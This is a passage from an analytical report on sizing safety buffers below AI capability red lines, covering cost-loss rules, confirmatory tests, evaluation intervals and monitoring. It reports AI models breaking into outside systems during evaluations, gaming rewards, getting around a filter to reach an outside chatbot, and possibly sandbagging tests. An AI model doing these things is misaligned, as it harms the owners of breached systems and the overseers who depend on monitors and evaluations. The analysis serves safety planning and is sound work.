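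This ambiguity could lead someone to remove a buffer by mistake. Suppose a developer adds 8.2 points to every forecast and records only the total. Its errors will average about −8.2 points, and anyone who later corrects the forecasts for their average error will remove the margin. The developer should record its central estimate and its margin separately. Roulston and Smith give a related reason to publish probabilities, which is that a warning without one hides an assumption about its recipients' cost ratio. A government might want to act on a 0.1% chance that a company would ignore.

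### Fixing the miss rate first

A developer can also choose a maximum miss rate, such as 1%, and then use the narrowest buffer that meets it, without having to assign a value to the harm from a catastrophe. This resembles the approach to statistical testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s, which caps the rate of one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible.

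A 1% chance of a miss at the alert level gives a buffer of 11.6 points, the same as a cost ratio of 0.01 under the cost-loss rule, so every fixed miss rate implies some view of the costs. If halting becomes five times as expensive, the cost-loss rule cuts the buffer to 8.2 points, while a fixed miss rate keeps it at 11.6. With a fixed miss rate, a company can't shrink the buffer by exaggerating the cost of halting, but the buffer also won't shrink if that cost really rises.

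A developer has to state the denominator of its miss rate. In the 400-run example with an alert level of 65, a forecast at the alert level has a 16% chance of a miss, but only 6% of the models that reach the red line go undetected, and 1.5% of all runs end in a miss. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of runs. If 20 runs each have an independent 1% chance of a miss, the combined chance is 18%. To keep it near 1%, the developer would have to limit each run's chance to 0.05%, which requires a buffer of 16.5 points.

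The cap can come from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting this limit first, tracing how a model could cause the harm, and using the result to help choose capability thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Some limits fall faster than the harm rises. A Dutch nuclear limit sets the maximum probability of an accident that kills 10 people at 1 in 100,000 a year, and divides it by 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths.

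*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of limits on how often accidents that kill at least 1,000 people can be tolerated. These ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. The paper tentatively suggests that AI companies use this range for the threshold of their higher safety level, and a limit 100 times stricter for the level below. Both would apply to the risk before safeguards.

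To turn such a limit into a buffer, a developer also needs to know how many forecasts it makes each year at the alert level and how likely an unprotected crossing is to cause the accident. Suppose it makes four forecasts a year, and an unprotected crossing has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. To stay within one such accident in 10,000 years, each forecast can have a miss chance of at most 0.0001/(4 × 0.01), or 0.25%. With a known standard deviation of 5 points, the buffer is 14.0 points. The strictest limit in the survey would require about 29 points, but it relies on a miss chance of one in 400 million, which no record of AI forecasts could support. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accept that very low probabilities are hard to measure, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI without determining them.

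Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

Many industries combine a cap on risk with a comparison of costs. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires operators to keep reducing risks until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI developer could similarly cap the chance of a miss at 5%, which requires a buffer of at least 8.2 points, and then widen the buffer for as long as the extra halts are worth their cost.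 If its cost ratio is 0.01 and "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, it should halt at a 0.1% chance and use a buffer of 15.5 points. This combination seems the most defensible, because a company can't justify a buffer below the minimum and a regulator can still consider the cost of halting.

### What if the loss has no limit?

Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss. If L is infinite, H/L is zero, and the developer should halt whenever the chance of a crossing is above zero. Under a normal distribution, that chance is always above zero, so the developer could never train anything. Critics can use this to argue that the cost-loss rule fails in the cases that matter most.

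Taken literally, an infinite L would rule out training with excellent safeguards as well as training with none, because safeguards sometimes fail and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the average loss infinite. One reply is that L is the loss from an unprotected crossing, so the developer needs to halt only until its safeguards are ready, but a crossing is also unprotected if the safeguards fail.

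Halting may not remove the danger either. If a less careful developer could cause the same catastrophe, halting and continuing both carry an infinite average loss, and the only sensible way to compare them is by which makes the catastrophe less likely. A permanent halt is then not automatically the better choice. This argument is also convenient for any company that would prefer to continue, so it needs evidence about what competitors would do.

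The limits in other industries suggest a more practical answer, since regulators tolerate less risk of larger disasters but don't require zero risk. An alert with a zero threshold would also be useless as a warning because every AI model would set it off. In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance likewise falls to zero when warnings never stop.

If L is very large but finite, the buffer can still be manageable. When L is a million times H, a developer that knows its standard deviation is 5 needs a buffer of 23.8 points, which puts the alert level at 46.2. When L is a billion times H, it needs 30 points. In both cases, the developer could keep training weaker models.

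The objection is stronger when the developer knows little about its forecast errors. With eight past errors, and a missed crossing treated as a million times as bad as halting, the prediction formula gives a buffer of about 75 points. That is more than the distance from the red line to zero, so even a model forecast to score zero would trigger a halt. To justify training at all, the developer would need other evidence to rule out an error that large, such as results from many similar small models.

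## What does halting a run cost, and when is a further test better?

Halting a large training run can waste millions of dollars of computing power a day, and the halts that followed safety incidents in 2026 lasted from 11 days to several weeks. A further test is usually much cheaper. Suppose a test costs a hundredth as much as a halt and catches four-fifths of real crossings. In that case, the developer in the running example should start testing when a forecast comes within about 18 points of the red line, and halt without waiting for a test when it comes within about 8 points. Using these two alert levels costs less on average than using any single level.

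### What goes into the cost

Idle hardware is the easiest cost to estimate. If a run uses 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, and each rents for $2 an hour, the total is 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million a day. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but the rental price is a reasonable guide to what they could earn elsewhere. At this price, a two-week halt wastes up to $67 million, and the hypothetical $50 million halt in the earlier cost-loss example lasts a little over ten days.

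The idle cost is usually lower than $4.8 million a day, because a developer can give the chips other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it held back its largest run in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Suppose three-quarters of the 100,000 accelerators move to work worth 80% as much as the halted run. The remaining idle chips cost $1.2 million a day and the reassigned chips lose $0.7 million a day in value, for a total of $1.9 million. The $4.8 million is therefore an upper bound on the idle cost, but not on the cost of the whole halt.

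A halt can also delay revenue. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a two-week halt delays $140 million. The company receives roughly the same money later if the model's successor also slips by two weeks, but loses those two weeks of sales if the successor arrives on its original date. Customers also go without the model in the meantime, including people who would have used it to find and fix security flaws. A regulator should count their loss in H, the cost of halting, even though little of it appears in the company's accounts.

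Moving staff has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, before the summer's incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The engineers were still doing useful work, so Anthropic lost time on the features rather than the full value of the engineers' salaries.

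Restarting is cheap if the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint, but sometimes the developer has to discard work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started to game its rewards. Anthropic didn't publish the cost, but three days on the hypothetical 100,000 accelerators would cost $14.4 million.

New safeguards can slow a restart too. After its July incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused research jobs individually to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A developer would need such monitoring at the red line anyway, so it counts toward the cost of a halt only if the alert was false and the developer would otherwise have gone without it.

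The greatest harm from halting a run may be that rivals catch up, which is also the hardest harm to put in dollars. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports Amodei's view that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

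Rivals gain much of what the halting company loses in this way, so the cost to society may be smaller than the cost to the company. It could be larger if the rival that takes the lead is less careful. If all the leading companies halt together, their relative positions barely change. A company that halts alone therefore has a higher H than one that halts under a rule binding everybody, and the cost-loss rule gives it a narrower buffer.

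### How long the 2026 halts lasted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyberattack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

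In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. It paused some of its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

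| What the company halted | How long the halt lasted | What the company said it cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks | No figure, but the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | No separate figure |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | No figure |
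| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, ending on October 1 | No figure |

The two-week figure understates how long OpenAI's first halt affected its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the largest run had restarted, but that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Neither company has published the dollar cost of a halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but only for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. That equals the cost of running the hypothetical 100,000 accelerators for one to three days, and it excludes the cost of delaying products or falling behind competitors.

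OpenAI's September halt began after a model in training got around a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. During the halt, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so finding it was a benefit to weigh against the halt's drawbacks. But the work didn't establish whether OpenAI's systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production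 safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic announced a longer delay in November, this time without an incident. It postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. At $4.8 million a day, six weeks of idle accelerators would cost $202 million. The real cost should be lower, since smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

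Outsiders can't easily check these costs. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also described one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even a real delay costs little if it falls in a natural gap between projects. Anthropic's share price doesn't help measure the cost, because although it rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

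A rough figure for H is enough to choose a buffer, as it is for the loss from a crossing. If the loss from a crossing is $5 billion, the buffer is 11.5 points for an 11-day halt costing $53 million and 8.7 points for a six-week halt costing $202 million.

The length of these halts depended mostly on how long the safeguards took to build. A developer that builds safeguards in advance can expect shorter halts, which lowers H and makes a wider buffer more practical.

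### When to test before halting

An alert doesn't have to lead straight to a halt. The developer can first run a confirmatory test, a slower and more thorough evaluation to find out whether the model has reached the red line. Suppose the test costs k and is always right, and the model changes too little during the test to affect the answer. As before, p is the chance of a crossing and L is the loss from an unprotected one. The developer has three choices:

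| | The model would reach the red line | The model would stay below it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | L | 0 | p × L |
| **Halt** | H | H | H |
| **Test, and halt if the test finds a crossing** | k + H | k | k + p × H |

Testing is cheaper than continuing when k + pH is less than pL. Rearranging gives p > k/(L − H). Testing is cheaper than halting when k + pH is less than H, which gives p < 1 − k/H. The developer should therefore test when:

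k/(L − H) < p < 1 − k/H

Suppose a halt costs 1 unit, crossing the red line costs 100, and a perfect test costs 0.01. The developer should then test whenever the chance of a crossing is between about 0.01% and 99%. With a known standard deviation of 5 points, that covers every forecast from 18.6 points below the red line to 11.6 points above it. Testing is therefore better than halting at once even when the forecast is 80 and the red line is at 70. There is still a 2.3% chance that the halt is unnecessary, and the test costs only 1% as much as a halt.

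Real tests miss things, and this changes the result a great deal. Suppose the test misses a fifth of true crossings but never raises a false alarm. If the model would cross, the developer now halts 80% of the time and suffers the full loss the other 20%. The average cost of testing becomes:

k + p × (0.8H + 0.2L)

Setting this below pL gives the lower limit, and setting it below H gives the upper one:

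k/(0.8 × (L − H)) < p < (H − k)/(0.8H + 0.2L)

With the same costs, the lower limit is 0.01/79.2, or 0.013%, and the upper limit is 0.99/20.8, or 4.8%. In the running example, the developer should test models with forecasts between 51.7 and 61.7, which are 18.3 and 8.3 points below the red line, and immediately halt any run with a higher forecast.

The upper limit is so low because a clean result from an imperfect test is only partly reassuring. Out of 1,000 models with a 4.8% chance of crossing, 48 would cross. The test catches about 38 of them and passes the other 10, along with the 952 safe models. A model that passes still has about a 1% chance of crossing, the level at which the cost-loss rule recommends a halt. If the initial chance were any higher, the developer would have to halt even after a clean result, so the money spent on the test would be wasted.

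### Why two alert levels beat one

With a single alert level, the same developer would halt every run with a forecast of 58.4 or more and do nothing about the rest. With the test added, the developer tests runs with forecasts between 58.4 and 61.7 instead of halting them, which costs less. It also tests runs with forecasts between 51.7 and 58.4, which would otherwise go unchecked.

In the earlier example of 400 training runs, the average total loss falls from 347 halts to 311. The whole reduction comes from the 100 runs with forecasts of 57, where the expected number of misses drops from 0.47 to 0.09. Forecasts of 62 are just above the upper alert level, so the developer still halts those runs. A perfect test would cut the total to 103, because the developer would halt only the 99 or so runs that would really cross the red line.

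The quality of the test mainly affects the upper level:

| Share of true crossings the test misses | Start testing | Halt without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 points below the red line | 11.6 points above the red line |
| 5% | 18.5 points below | 4.8 points below |
| 20% | 18.3 points below | 8.3 points below |
| 50% | 17.7 points below | 10.3 points below |

A developer that wants fewer unnecessary halts should therefore develop a test that misses less. Running the same test twice may not help, because if the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability the first time, the test will probably fail again for the same reason. A weak set-up might also have made the forecast too low, in which case the test is most likely to miss the models whose ability the forecast underestimated. The second test should use different tools and, ideally, different testers.

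False alarms in the test affect the lower level more than the upper one. If the test wrongly reports a crossing for 5% of safe models, testing becomes worthwhile only at about 16 points below the red line, while the upper level hardly changes.

The case for two alert levels is stronger when the developer has only eight past errors. A single level then needs a buffer of 15.9 points instead of 11.6, because the developer knows little about rare, large errors. With two levels, the buffer for an immediate halt grows only from 8.3 to 10.2 points, because eight errors describe the curve better at a 4.8% chance than they do for rarer errors. The buffer for testing grows from 18 to 36 points, so the developer would test any model with a forecast above 34. That is a lot of testing, but the added uncertainty leads mostly to extra tests rather than extra halts.

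All these figures assume that a test costs 1% as much as a halt. For a two-week halt, that is about three and a half hours of time on all the accelerators. The developer could keep the cost this low by testing a saved copy of the model on a small share of its accelerators while training continues, but it would then have to lower both alert levels by the capability growth it expects before the result arrives. If it stops training for a three-day test instead, the test costs about 21% as much as the halt. Testing is then worthwhile only once the model is within 13.9 points of the red line, and halting at once becomes the better choice within 8.9 points.

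Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Claude models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems were all taking evaluations at the time. A developer should add this risk to k, the cost of a test. If a test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident as costly as ten halts, the risk adds 0.01, doubling k. This moves the start of testing only to 17.4 points below the red line, so a developer facing a small risk of this kind should still test, but inside strong barriers.

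OpenAI uses a staged system to monitor how its models behave, though not to measure their capabilities. Detectors that use little compute check everything a model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A confirmatory test needs a similar deadline, because otherwise training continues by default when the result is slow or unclear.

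In the September incident, detection was fast enough, but the halt was delayed. The monitoring system flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. A developer with two alert levels should rehearse the halt as well as the test.

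### Do people stop responding to false alarms?

Almost every test near the lower alert level will come back clean. With a 0.013% chance of a crossing, a test that misses a fifth of crossings would find one about once in 10,000 tests. Staff who see only clean results might come to treat the test as a formality, and they could respond less well to a real alert.

Tornado warnings in the United States provide some of the best field evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because roughly three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different rates of recent false alarms. Where that rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, after allowing for other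 differences. The study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings, so it is only indirect evidence that they had stopped listening.

Surveys of the public have given mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet their beliefs about the false-alarm rate didn't match the real rate, so it is less clear that they were reacting to false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Surveys rely on what people say they do, so these results don't overturn the casualty figures, but they make it less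 certain that false alarms have a large effect.

The evidence applies only partly to an AI company because, unlike a weather service, the company can set the response to an alert in advance. But its employees see every false alarm, know what it cost, and may work beside colleagues who want the run to continue.

Anthropic has reported one failure that resembles alarm fatigue. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers sceptical. The reviewers also had a heavy workload, because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

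A developer can allow for some fatigue when sizing the buffer. If staff wrongly dismiss one in ten of the crossings that the confirmatory test finds, the share of crossings that go undetected rises from 20% to 28%, and the buffer for an immediate halt should grow from 8.3 to 9.1 points. This increase is too small to justify raising the alert level to avoid false alarms.

Ignoring the upper alert is far more dangerous. At a forecast of 72, the model has about a 66% chance of reaching the red line, and a wider buffer gives no protection if managers let the run continue. The upper alert should therefore halt the run automatically, and anyone who wants to cancel the halt should have to give written reasons to someone who isn't responsible for finishing the model.

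## How much margin does the time between evaluations use up?

A model that scores just under the alert level can keep improving until the next test, so part of the buffer has to cover that growth. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, growth between tests could use up a factor of four of the sixfold buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Faster progress would leave even less. Testing more often can limit the growth between tests, but it also produces more false alarms.

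### How a model overshoots the alert level

Suppose the developer in the running example has an alert level of 60 and tests its model every three months. The model scores 59.9, so nobody raises an alert and training continues. If effective compute doubles every two months and each doubling adds 4 points, the model gains 6 points before the next test. The developer then takes a month to run that test, study the results and stop training, and the model gains another 2 points. Its score is then 67.9, nearly 8 points above the alert level, even though both tests were accurate and everybody followed the rules.

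The buffer has to cover this overshoot as well as the error margin:

buffer = growth between tests + growth during the test and response + error margin

Suppose the developer's eight past errors, with a standard deviation of 5 points, came from predicting scores this far ahead. The error margin for a 5% chance of a miss is then 10.0 points, so the buffer should be 18 points (6 + 2 + 10) and the alert level 52. A 10-point buffer would leave only 2 points for error, and a model just under the alert level would have more than a one-in-three chance of crossing the red line before anyone stopped it.

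The developer can remove most of the response growth by pausing training during the test, but then it pays for idle hardware. Alerts based on forecasts of the finished model need no allowance for growth during training.

Capabilities may also grow unevenly. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a partly trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning would add, and promised to fine-tune such models before testing them. A developer that skips this step could see steady gains during training and then a jump at the end that exceeds its growth allowance.

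### What the fourfold interval left for error

The parts of a buffer measured in effective compute multiply rather than add, so if the total buffer is 6x and compute can grow 4x between evaluations, the remaining margin is 6/4, or 1.5x. Anthropic meant this margin to cover training that continued during the tests, not to serve as a reserve for error.

Suppose Anthropic had paused training during every test and left the whole factor of 1.5 to cover errors. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, keeping the chance of a miss to 5% requires a standard deviation of at most a factor of 1.28 (1.5^(1/1.645)). About two-thirds of Anthropic's estimates of a model's distance from the red line would have to be within a factor of 1.28 of the true distance. This calculation is an illustration and isn't from Anthropic's policy.

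At 4 points per doubling, a factor of 1.28 is only 1.4 points. The developer in the running example, with a known standard deviation of 5 points, would need a factor of 4.2 to cover error alone. Multiplying that by the fourfold interval gives a buffer of about 17-fold.

The worst case is uncommon, because most models would reach the alert level partway between two tests. If every point in the interval is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a sixfold buffer keeps the average chance of a miss at or below 5% as long as the standard deviation is no more than a factor of 1.7, which is still a demanding level of accuracy.

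Anthropic's policy suggested that more dangerous models might need a test after every twofold increase. With the buffer still at sixfold, more frequent tests leave much more room for error:

| Increase between tests | Left for error | Largest standard deviation for a 5% miss chance | Tests per 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.28 times | About 3 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.52 times | About 4 |
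| 2 times | 3 times | 1.95 times | About 7 |
| 1.5 times | 4 times | 2.32 times | About 11 |

The extra tests don't all have to be thorough. The policy allowed staff to start with a simple multiple-choice test and continue to harder ones only if the model did well.

### When progress speeds up

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared the model's time horizon with a long-run trend that doubled every seven months and a more recent one that doubled every four. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. These rates have very different effects on a buffer of fixed size:

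| Doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 180 days | How long a fourfold buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 6 months |

With a test every 90 days, a twofold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for response and error if the horizon doubles every seven months, but nothing if it doubles every 89 days. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, so a developer can't convert these factors directly into test points.

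METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's own index of test results, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in the running example were 1.9 times as fast, the overshoot would rise from 8 points to 15.2 and the required buffer from 18 points to 25.2. With an 18-point buffer, the worst-case miss chance would rise from 5% to about 31%. To return it to 5% with the same buffer, the developer would have to test about every five weeks instead of every three months.

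METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. A developer that scheduled tests by raw compute would therefore test no more often than before. Effective compute would reflect the change, but only if staff kept their estimate up to date.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. He points out that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. A developer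 should therefore measure growth on the test that defines its red line, rather than use a rate from another test.

The rate of past growth may be easier to estimate than a model's current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. Like AISI's check of its own trend, this analysis can't rule out a future change in the trend.

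A developer can also make a new growth projection at each evaluation. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and current horizons, and projected each combination six months ahead. It also started each projection about two months early, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the estimated horizon. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be below the level needed for the catastrophic risks it was considering.

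By March 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that an upper limit based on past growth can be too low for the industry as a whole. It doesn't prove the projection wrong, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models, assumed no break in the trend and used an older set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which would increase the error margin as well as the growth allowance.

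### More tests, more false alarms

Suppose the developer compares each test result with its forecast to find out whether progress has become faster than expected. If it raises an alarm whenever a result is more than 8.2 points above the forecast, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Checks that reuse the same tasks tend to repeat the same errors, so the real chance of a false alarm would be lower, but the extra checks would also provide less new information. How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A 46% chance of an unnecessary confirmatory test each year may be acceptable, but the same chance of an unnecessary halt probably isn't.

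To bring the yearly chance of a false alarm back to 5%, the developer would have to cut the chance at each check to 0.43% by ignoring any result less than 13.2 points above the forecast. If models then began to beat their forecasts by an average of 5 points, each check would have only a 5% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 26% under the earlier, lower threshold.

Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, reduces this problem by combining evidence from several checks. The developer keeps a running total of its forecast errors, subtracts a small allowance each time, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

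new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart subtracts a fixed allowance from each error, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains that the allowance is usually half the shift one wants to detect. To detect an average error of +5 points, the developer would subtract 2.5 points each time. If its next five errors are +6, +4, +8, +3 and +9, the total rises to 3.5, 5, 10.5, 11 and 17.5. With a limit of 15 points, the alarm sounds at the fifth check, although no single error reached two standard deviations.

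JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, compares CUSUM with a chart that tests each result separately. With a common setting, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 465 checks and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 checks. The other chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks and detects the same shift after about 44.

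These settings suit factories that take measurements every hour. A developer making 12 checks a year could accept more frequent false alarms in return for faster detection. If it watches only for positive errors, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages are:

| CUSUM limit | Checks between false alarms | Checks to detect a 5-point shift | Checks needed when judging each error separately, with equally rare false alarms |
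|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 39 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 15 points | 118 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 20 points | 337 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 25 points | 930 | 10.4 | 52 |

With monthly checks and a limit of 10 points, the developer would have a false alarm about every three years and would detect the shift in four to five months. With four forecasts a year, detection would take more than a year. CUSUM's advantage is small at this setting and becomes large only when the developer needs false alarms to be very rare.

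*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same trade-off with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation that starts after 500 observations. CUSUM detects the shift after another 60 observations. With half the alarm limit, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

Xie and colleagues cite proofs that judging each result separately gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, while CUSUM minimizes the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. A developer could use both, with a high limit on single errors to catch sudden jumps and a running total to catch slower drift. After a change, the buffer will be too narrow until one of these methods raises an alarm. The developer should then widen the buffer until it has new estimates of growth and error.

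### How weak tests delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model testing that can miss dangers. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect an AI model that has reached that level. The estimate of the AI model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never give false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

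If sensitivity is constant, the chance that the tests have not detected a crossing is:

exp(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

In one example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a ten-unit scale, with the threshold at 5. Strong tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. Tests with a quarter of the sensitivity take 1.5 steps when they detect it, and miss it completely just under 10% of the time. If sensitivity falls sharply beyond level 6, because evaluators haven't built tests for more severe dangers, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 10% for the strong tests and 40% for the weak ones.

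Bova and colleagues' formula gives a buffer if the threshold is treated as the alert level, although they don't calculate one themselves. For a 5% chance that the model reaches the red line undetected, the buffer should be about 3 divided by the sensitivity. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which reproduce the published results, give buffers of 1.5 and 6 units. With the red line at 5, a 6-unit buffer would put the alert level below zero, so the weak tests could not meet the 5% target at any alert level.

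The paper gives several reasons detection might come late. Competition can reduce spending on new tests, so models outgrow the early ones, even if those worked well at first. Faster progress leaves less time to build replacements. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, and staff under a deadline might dismiss a real warning as a false positive.

Bova and colleagues conclude that developers and governments should divide their spending between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. If they test only near the current level, their estimates fall further behind as models improve. If they test only around the red line, they can't see models approaching it and may not have a response ready. Starting late also costs more, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less evidence about how fast danger is rising.

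The model's numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from them, and they accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out false positives, which are one of the main drawbacks of frequent testing. Its results support building harder tests before AI systems need them, but a developer can't use it to choose a buffer without first measuring how often its own tests miss a capability.

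## How do fisheries, nuclear plants and measurement laboratories size their buffers?

Fisheries, nuclear plants and measurement laboratories all measure the error in their estimates and multiply it by a number that depends on how much risk they accept. European fisheries scientists want to be 95% sure that a fish stock is above its danger level, which takes a buffer of about 40% when errors are moderate. By contrast, managers on the US Pacific coast accept a 45% chance of allowing too large a catch, so their usual buffer for well-studied stocks is only about 7%. AI developers could use the same formulas, but they lack the long records of repeated measurement that these fields have.

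### Why one fishery's buffer is 40% and another's is 7%

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic. For many stocks it sets a limit biomass, a weight of breeding fish below which the stock may fail to replace itself. Scientists can only estimate how many fish there are, so ICES (2017) also defines a higher "precautionary" biomass, which works as an alert level. Magnusson, in *Bpa*, a manual page for fisheries software, gives the formula:

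precautionary biomass = limit biomass × exp(1.645 × σ)

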